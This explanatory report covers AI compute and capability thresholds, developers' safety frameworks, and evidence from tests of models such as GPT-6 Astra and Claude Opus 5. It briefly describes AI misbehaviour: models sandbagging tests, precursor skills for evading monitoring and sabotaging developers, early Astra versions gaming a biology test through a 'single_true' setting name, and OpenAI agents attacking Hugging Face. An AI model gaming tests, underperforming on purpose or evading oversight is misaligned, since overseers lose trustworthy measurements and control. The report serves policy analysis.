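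They propose that a regulator convert this extra computation into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 for each request. If its developer let it use 10^14, the regulator would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's threshold.

They suspect that few developers would use this loophole, because it would make every answer more expensive. That is a good reason to expect restraint from a company with millions of customers, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since a criminal who needs only one way into a bank's network can afford to pay a lot for a single answer. The fix also gives up much of what made compute attractive, because a developer can forecast its training run but nobody knows before training how much computation people will later let the model use.

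The direction of the effect is well supported, but all these estimates of its size are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, gives the same reasons to think compute thresholds will erode, relying on Hooker and on Pistillo and Villalobos.

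### Narrow models and hidden training runs

Compute is a much weaker guide to the danger of specialised models. Biological tools, such as models that predict the structure of proteins, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. Data quality matters more, and researchers have done little work on how these tools improve with compute. A threshold low enough to include them would cover so many laboratories that Heim and Koessler are unsure whether it makes sense.

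Hooker thinks the American order's separate threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, may have been too low, because the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing more dangerous than its predecessors. She also shows that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, since the general threshold of 10^26, a thousand times higher, would then apply. Galactica-120B, a general model, can already work with biological sequences although its developers didn't train it mainly on them. A compute threshold for biological models would therefore cover some harmless models and miss some capable ones, and changing the number wouldn't fix both problems.

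The claim that outsiders can check compute also has a weakness. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses proposals to make data centres verify their customers' identities. To spare ordinary customers, the proposals cover only those who use enough computation to train a very large model. A developer that split its training among several data centres might stay below the limit at each one. Transformer replies that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, because it could be caught. This argument is persuasive for today's frontier models, but less so once a capability becomes cheap enough for a small, little-known company to develop.

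### What could replace compute?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from three academic and policy leaders, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that lawmakers be able to change both what a threshold measures and its value. Possible replacements for the current measure are the developer's size, the number of users and benchmark scores.

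Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed what they call entity-based regulation, which is triggered by a fact about the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties that apply across its work on advanced AI. It could no longer escape them by using distillation or extra computation, and a regulator could find its spending in its accounts. The weakness is that the rule could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, which falling costs make more likely. A trigger based on revenue instead of spending would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

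California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computation became cheaper, a growing share of the models above 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million to train and so been exempt.

The number of users indicates how many people a faulty model could harm. The EU already requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, and the AI Act lists user numbers among the criteria for classifying a model as having systemic risk. But a model has no users until its developer releases it, so a threshold based on user numbers would apply too late to stop one of the first users from building a weapon. Users of open-weight models are also hard to count because anyone can copy the models.

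Hooker and Cohere prefer benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Hooker would direct audits each year to the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked by an index of several measures related to risk. The cutoff would adjust as models improve, but someone would first have to decide which models to rank. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, listed more than a million at the end of 2024, so auditing even the top 5 percent of them would mean more than 50,000 audits. Transformer objects that measuring dangerous capabilities in every new model would ruin many startups, and Heim and Koessler warn that developers could make a model underperform on purpose. An early draft of SB 1047 used benchmarks to set a fixed level of capability instead. It would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even as the compute needed to reach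 that level fell.

These measures suit the camps differently. The halt camp needs a compute threshold most, because a limit on training has to apply before a model exists. It would also need the threshold to be an absolute number that is lowered over time, since one tied to the largest run rises with every new record. The conditional camp can accept compute as a filter if capability tests decide what happens next. The light-touch camp would probably find a test based on company size easiest to accept, at least if it triggers only disclosure, because it leaves small developers alone and doesn't limit how large a model anyone may train. David Bellamy's institute, with its open-source tools, would have reason to prefer a revenue test to one based on research spending.

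## Which capabilities do the developers' own frameworks treat as triggers?

Most developers' safety frameworks treat the ability to help with biological or chemical weapons as a trigger, along with the ability to help with cyberattacks. About half add the ability to take over AI research. The frameworks set out how a company will respond when its tests find one of these capabilities, since the amount of training compute can't show whether a model has them. Three of the most detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, cover much the same dangers but define them differently and promise different responses when a model becomes that dangerous.

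### If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place

The frameworks are built on if-then commitments, as Holden Karnofsky calls them in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). The developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and to delaying release or development if it needs more time to prepare them. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure consumers can't easily get that help from it. By choosing tripwires in advance, a company can prepare expensive safeguards before it needs them, without slowing down while its models are still harmless.

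Karnofsky proposes five conditions for a good tripwire. Releasing a model with the capability widely and without safeguards should add to the dangers society already faces. The safeguards should be difficult to put in place, since a developer can add easy ones without any commitment. The possible damage should be very large, with a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a "substantial" chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description should be concrete enough to guide the design of a test, and the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon. Because the probabilities are not given as numbers, two people could agree on what a catastrophe would cost and still disagree about whether to set a tripwire.

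He thinks six capabilities are good candidates for triggers. Two are advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon, and helping a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging ones. Two more are helping a similar state programme with cyberattacks, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion much cheaper, measured for example in votes changed per dollar, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. He calls the list a sketch and accepts that closer analysis might overturn any of it.

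Karnofsky would pair tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could in principle run and use to make decisions. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier ones. Failing an easier test can be reassuring, because a model that gets basic questions about growing viruses wrong is unlikely to coach an amateur through the whole process. But a model that passes may or may not be dangerous, so as models improve and more of them pass, developers need the limit eval as a backstop. Before then, the limit eval gives people who design easier tests a target, because failing an easier test should be strong evidence that a model would fail the limit eval.

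When Karnofsky wrote, companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He did not criticize them for this, because working everything out first could have taken years and the companies were not waiting for such analysis before building larger models.

### What most frameworks include

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Most also set limits: nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

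Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly as many cover cyberattacks, but only six cover automated AI research. Cohere's is the one that leaves out weapons. It covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which is consistent with Cohere's complaint that compute thresholds don't address present harms. Nvidia's framework includes conditions for halting development, which suggests that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects to legal compulsion rather than to the idea that development might have to stop.

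Few of the frameworks define their thresholds with numbers. METR found that only xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely heavily on scores on standard tests. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while people are still learning how to assess the risks. The Frontier Model Forum's pathogen example is also qualitative.

### Biological and chemical weapons

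The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI sets two levels for every danger it tracks. A High model significantly increases existing risks, and a Critical one creates a new kind of threat. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (as reproduced by METR) that enables a novice to create a known threat. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could do catastrophic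 damage. It reaches Google DeepMind's level, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough extra help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Suppose a model can coach a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but can't help with spreading it. OpenAI's definition requires only that the model enable a novice like this graduate to create the threat, so the model would reach High. Anthropic's definition also requires help with deploying the weapon, so the model might fall short. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the model's help adds in the company's attack scenarios, which might be too little to reach its threshold if nobody can spread the pathogen.

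The companies differ on who counts as a novice. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example. Microsoft calls someone with that kind of education "medium-skilled" and has a separate category for the low-skilled. Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources and doesn't mention their education.

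Anthropic and OpenAI also each have a higher level. Anthropic's concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities could use the model to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop such a weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". A model that enables a leading specialist to develop such a threat, but can't replace the specialist, would therefore reach OpenAI's level but not Anthropic's.

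OpenAI's Critical level also includes a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help, even if the threat is already known. Google DeepMind has no separate level for novel weapons.

#### Help compared with what?

A company has to judge how much a model helps against a baseline of what people could do without it. OpenAI's baseline for its biological High level is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline in its threshold for novel weapons but gives none in its threshold for known weapons.

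A fixed baseline keeps many small advances from adding up unnoticed. If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, each looks like a minor advance on the one before, but the fifth leaves the novice ten points more likely to succeed than with no model at all.

Meta's framework uses the outcome-based approach described by the Frontier Model Forum. A model crosses its threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this means a second model with the same dangerous ability would not cross the threshold, because attackers could already use the first. This makes some sense for a company assessing how much risk its own release adds, but it would be a poor rule for a government concerned with total risk.

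### Cyberattack

Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattack. According to METR, the 2025 version covered cyber operations, and Amodei's proposed law would require outside tests for this danger. Anthropic says its policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and that it handles other concerns elsewhere, such as in its rules for users. But a company without a cyberattack threshold has not said in advance which cyber capability would require stronger safeguards.

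OpenAI has a Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can independently discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that Astra is its first model at this level.

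Google DeepMind asks instead whether a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. That depends partly on the defenders. If banks and hospitals use similar models to find and fix their own security flaws, a very capable hacking model may add little expected harm. It could then reach OpenAI's Critical level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

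Google DeepMind uses the same reasoning to decide how carefully to guard such a model. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal one, but thinks that automated defence and society's ability to adapt make the strongest security unnecessary, given that it would slow innovation. Better defences can keep a model below DeepMind's threshold, so the threshold reflects some of the optimism of people who would give a hacking model to defenders.

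Developers treat persuasion, another of Karnofsky's candidates, even less consistently. Google DeepMind has an "exploratory" level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse, and Anthropic has no threshold for it.

### Automated AI research

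Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Even if no one misuses such a model, it could speed up AI progress so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

Anthropic's threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic would compare the new pace with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

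Because progress compounds, a doubled pace means more than it may seem. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before and also get three times as much out of each operation. The combined gain is:

3 × 3 = 9

At double the pace, they would fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

The gain is therefore 81-fold, whereas doubling the annual ninefold gain would give 18-fold. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't always double progress.

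In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI could be responsible for much of the progress without crossing the threshold. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools kept it at that usual rate, AI would have doubled the pace people could have managed alone. The threshold still would not apply, because the overall pace would not have changed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

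Google DeepMind has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has risen "substantially" above historical rates. This level can't give much warning, because the speed-up must already have happened. Anthropic's threshold also covers a speed-up the company expects. A model reaches Google DeepMind's automation level if it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A model that could replace every researcher at four times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

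OpenAI tracks the same danger under the name "AI self-improvement" and applies its High and Critical levels to it.

### What follows when a model crosses a level

The table shows what each company says it will do. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The numbered security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect model weights against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind's "2+" is level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

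| Level | Safeguards | Effect on release and development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | Filters on answers, controlled access for trusted users, security against theft | No specific promise to delay |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | At least the same protections, for a wider range of uses | No specific promise to delay |
| Anthropic: automated research | Logs of all critical AI development, checks on the model's behaviour, research into much stronger security | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
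| OpenAI: High | Security controls during development and safeguards before release | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI: Critical | Safeguards during development as well | Development also depends on safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: weapons and cyberattack | Security level 2+ and a safety case | No general release until the company finds the remaining risk acceptable; internal use may continue |
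| Google DeepMind: research acceleration | Security level 3 and a safety case | The same condition, which also covers high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind: research automation | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it, and a safety case | The same condition, which also covers high-risk internal use |

None of these levels is an absolute limit. OpenAI can release a model even at its Critical level if it adds stronger safeguards, as it planned to do with Astra. Google DeepMind can continue development above any of its levels as long as it considers its security adequate.

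Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in the more likely case of several close competitors, some of them careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

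The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter, committing the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons, for example, it plans to extend its existing protections, but it recommends that every frontier developer show that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or reliably misuse its model. That would probably require security close to RAND's level 4. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

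Anthropic's definition of dangerous help to people with basic technical backgrounds stayed almost the same through these changes. The main differences in the 2025 wording quoted by METR are that it also covers radiological and nuclear weapons and doesn't mention catastrophic damage. But Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to stop. This supports the idea that the consequence of crossing a threshold is harder to accept than the threshold itself, though it is only one company's decision about its own conduct.

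Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do when it decides whether to release a model, although it uses a fixed baseline to decide whether the model is dangerous. It reasons that if those other models are equally capable and poorly protected, its own release probably adds little risk. Once one careless company releases a dangerous model, others may therefore need fewer safeguards for theirs. Anthropic also allows this kind of reasoning, but if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must join the chief executive in approving the risk report.

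### Thresholds for early signs of danger

Safeguards can take longer to build than a model takes to become dangerous. Companies can gain time by setting thresholds for precursor capabilities, which are simpler skills that a dangerous capability depends on. Before a model could secretly sabotage its developer's work, for example, it would have to understand its situation and get around basic monitoring.

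A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for these two skills when the company "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. This wording is more cautious than that of the higher levels, because uncertainty alone triggers a response. The company then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from its own use of the model, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

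This is one of the "tracked capability levels" that Google DeepMind introduced in April 2026. Another covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes these levels as an improvement. The company also uses "alert thresholds" for its main levels, which warn that a model might reach a level before its next full assessment. The company can move an alert threshold if it decides the model is still far from dangerous.

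In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that they weren't needed at the capability level it first chose. OpenAI also studies autonomous replication, along with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), but classes both as research areas for which it is still developing tests.

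Precursors work best as triggers for closer scrutiny. Many harmless models will have the simpler skills, so restricting them all would be expensive and would probably lose support. Developers can also choose the wrong precursor if a model becomes dangerous by an unexpected route. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible for automated research, where the current threshold is very high, but it has not yet added any.

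### Does vague wording let a developer decide afterwards?

A company that defines "significant" help, runs the tests and judges the results can wait to see how useful a model is before deciding whether it has crossed the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the document isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. The critique adds that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The analysis of Google DeepMind's update similarly faults the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

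Google DeepMind's text partly supports this complaint. The company may use weaker security than it recommends if it considers that level adequate for other reasons, such as matching the security of similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It also acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

Anthropic ran into this problem with an earlier threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was a cautious response to a doubtful case, though the company was free to do less.

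Exact rules have also caused problems. Anthropic's first policy named specific tests and required a safety margin wide enough that a model trained with six times as much compute would still be below the threshold. The company later found that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, and concluded that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or give warnings too early. It now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, without specifying what evidence the argument should use.

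Flexible standards can work when someone other than the developer applies them. A law against dangerous driving doesn't define "dangerous" in miles an hour, but a court decides the case, not the driver. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own recommendations, saying it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make that judgement for Anthropic's models, though in some cases they need approval from the board and the trust.

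Lawmakers have started to make the wording of thresholds matter more. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, companies should define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. But developers define those thresholds themselves, so a company can obey the law with a threshold worded so loosely that none of its models would ever count as crossing it.

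## How can anyone tell that a capability threshold has been crossed?

A developer can show that a model has a dangerous capability by getting the model to use it. Showing that a model lacks the capability is much harder, because the model may have failed a test only because the testers gave poor instructions or stopped too soon. Two people who accept the same written threshold can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed it, depending on whether they require proof that the capability is present or proof that it is absent.

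### Ruling a capability in or out

Some capabilities are easy to confirm. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host who wants binding rules to slow AI companies down, points out that whether a model can find unknown security flaws in widely used software is a yes-or-no question. Finding one real flaw confirms the capability, but even a hundred failures don't rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's tests and safeguards, describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Better prompts, further training, more time or extra tools might bring out abilities that the testers missed.

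Refusals also make low scores hard to interpret. A model trained to decline dangerous requests loses points on questions it could have answered, so OpenAI also calculates a cautious score that counts every refusal as a success. On one test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, below OpenAI's mark of 80 percent. Counting refusals as successes raised the score for the same answers to 90 percent, above the mark.

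Chance also affects test results. Suppose a law restricts any model that can carry out a certain attack at least half the time, and a laboratory lets each model try 20 times. One regulator restricts a model only if the test shows that it is over the threshold. It requires at least 15 successes, which a model exactly at the threshold would achieve only about 2 percent of the time. A second regulator restricts every model unless the test shows that it is under the threshold, which takes 5 or fewer successes, so it restricts any model that succeeds 6 or more times.

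| Model's true success rate | Chance of restriction with a mark of 15 | Chance of restriction with a mark of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Almost 0% | 58% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 87% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 60% | 13% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 42% | Almost 100% |

The first regulator has an even chance of restricting a model whose true success rate is about 72 percent, while the second has an even chance at about 28 percent. Both have a written threshold of 50 percent, but moving the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer lowers the effective threshold by more than 40 percentage points.

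With 200 attempts instead of 20 and the same tolerance for error, the two effective thresholds would be about 57 and 43 percent, so better measurement reduces the disagreement. But more attempts don't help if the task poorly represents a real attack or the testers use bad tools, because the same error affects every attempt.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argued that at higher levels of danger the burden should fall on the developer. Kasirzadeh examined the first version of Anthropic's policy and was especially concerned about false negatives, dangerous models that a company wrongly places at a lower level. The article proposed a wider safety margin, so that a company would apply the stricter level even to a model whose estimated risk was somewhat below it. It also suggested tying financial obligations to how accurately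 a company classifies its models.

The drawback, shown in the first row of the table, is that the second regulator would more often than not restrict a model with a true success rate of 30 percent, which the law was never meant to cover. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the attack would be and how useful the model is.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already applied the safeguards for its lower danger level, High, to models that might not have reached it. In June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached that level in biology. In February 2026, it released the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. This kind of caution burdens the company fairly little, because development can continue even though users run into more refusals and filters.

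Caution is more burdensome at the Critical level, because that level also requires safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests. Without waiting for proof, it paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including in training.

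On 1 September, OpenAI went further and designated Astra Critical. Two days later it released the model to the public. It kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got a version that refuses such work more often. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the rest for OpenAI's other filters to catch. OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

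OpenAI paused training because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, not because Astra was so good at hacking, which is the reason Rodriguez gives for the pause in its biggest training run. OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the attack, and that it paused some training for two weeks afterwards and held back larger runs until it had secured the environments where it trains models. It restarted the biggest run on 28 August. According to Fortune (2026), the company didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened, so it had good reason to improve its monitoring whatever its tests of Astra showed.

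#### Was the evidence good enough?

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI didn't treat the score as a reliable measure of Astra's ability, because the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead.

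OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The flaws had all become public only between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it had broken out of a browser's protections and could run its own commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they told Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

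An outside laboratory, Irregular, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by developing attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". A browser and an operating system are important, but a sceptic could fairly say that two successes are not "many". OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading.

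The same question came up again on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved the 15 hardest challenges.

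The level was still Critical, but OpenAI tightened the default limits, and it accepts that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. No one could have predicted from the Critical level alone how much of a model's ability the public would be allowed to use.

### Can a chatbot help a novice make a virus?

Dangerous biological capabilities are harder to test than hacking, because it would be unsafe to have a model demonstrate them in full. Developers rely mainly on written questions, and the connection between good answers and success in a laboratory is uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on that connection, a randomized trial. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the trial's two funders but had no authority over its design.

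The trial involved 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks model how someone might build a virus from its genetic code.

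Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference too small to mean anything. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, but this could also have been chance. They struggled with the DNA task, partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

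The trial can't rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants based on expected success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. Fewer participants succeeded than expected, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result for the main measure is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

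An unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in the trial suggested that AI makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely for the models and people in the trial.

Each camp can find support in these numbers. The light-touch camp can argue against restricting models for dangers that have not been shown in practice, since even unfiltered models did not help more novices finish. The conditional camp can point to the progress at intermediate steps and ask for the trial to be repeated with each new generation, with restrictions ready if the gap widens. The halt camp can point to the weak statistics and the age of the models. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be suitable as a worst-case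 estimate, because models, tools and users' skills are all improving.

#### What developers concluded a year later

By September 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat. OpenAI used four written tests of laboratory skills and set most of the cutoffs at the 80th-percentile expert score. On virology questions, the cutoff was 31 percent and Astra scored 56 percent. With refusals counted as successes, Astra exceeded the cutoffs on three of the four tests. OpenAI calls the classification precautionary and says further laboratory studies might change it.

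This caution is sensible, but the scores don't prove that the model can help a novice. Hong and colleagues note that leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests when the novices in their trial were failing in the laboratory. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer, whereas an expert can spot it and ask a better question. The trial is a good reason to doubt that high written scores show any model can help a novice, but its null result is much weaker evidence of what a model from 2026 would do for the same beginners.

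In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with new ones. OpenAI likewise decided that GPT-6 Astra had not reached its Critical level in biology. Both companies were cautious in deciding whether their models had reached the lower level.

OpenAI's account shows how difficult the second part is. It used four tests of skills related to designing new pathogens. On one, which involved predicting how a change to a protein affects what the protein does, Astra scored 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The mark for a warning was 0.60, but the same score would have counted as a warning if the mark had been 0.40. OpenAI concedes that it was difficult to set marks for this test and two of the others. It based the marks on internal discussion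 and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary.

OpenAI also dropped two older tests. In one, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi doubts that the newer GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't".

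### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

To tell whether a model can automate AI research, a company has to judge the model's effect on the company's own work, and fewer of the usual tests are still useful. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, which its policy describes as dramatic acceleration.

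The evidence that a model hasn't crossed a threshold has become weaker as models have improved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Models were already scoring near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could do little to show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic's finding that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. These employees know the work well, but there were few of them, and they were judging their employer's product.

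METR's own best-known measure has the same problem. This measure, called a time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A result at 16 hours or more shows that a model can do long tasks, but not whether its time horizon is two days or two weeks.

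Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

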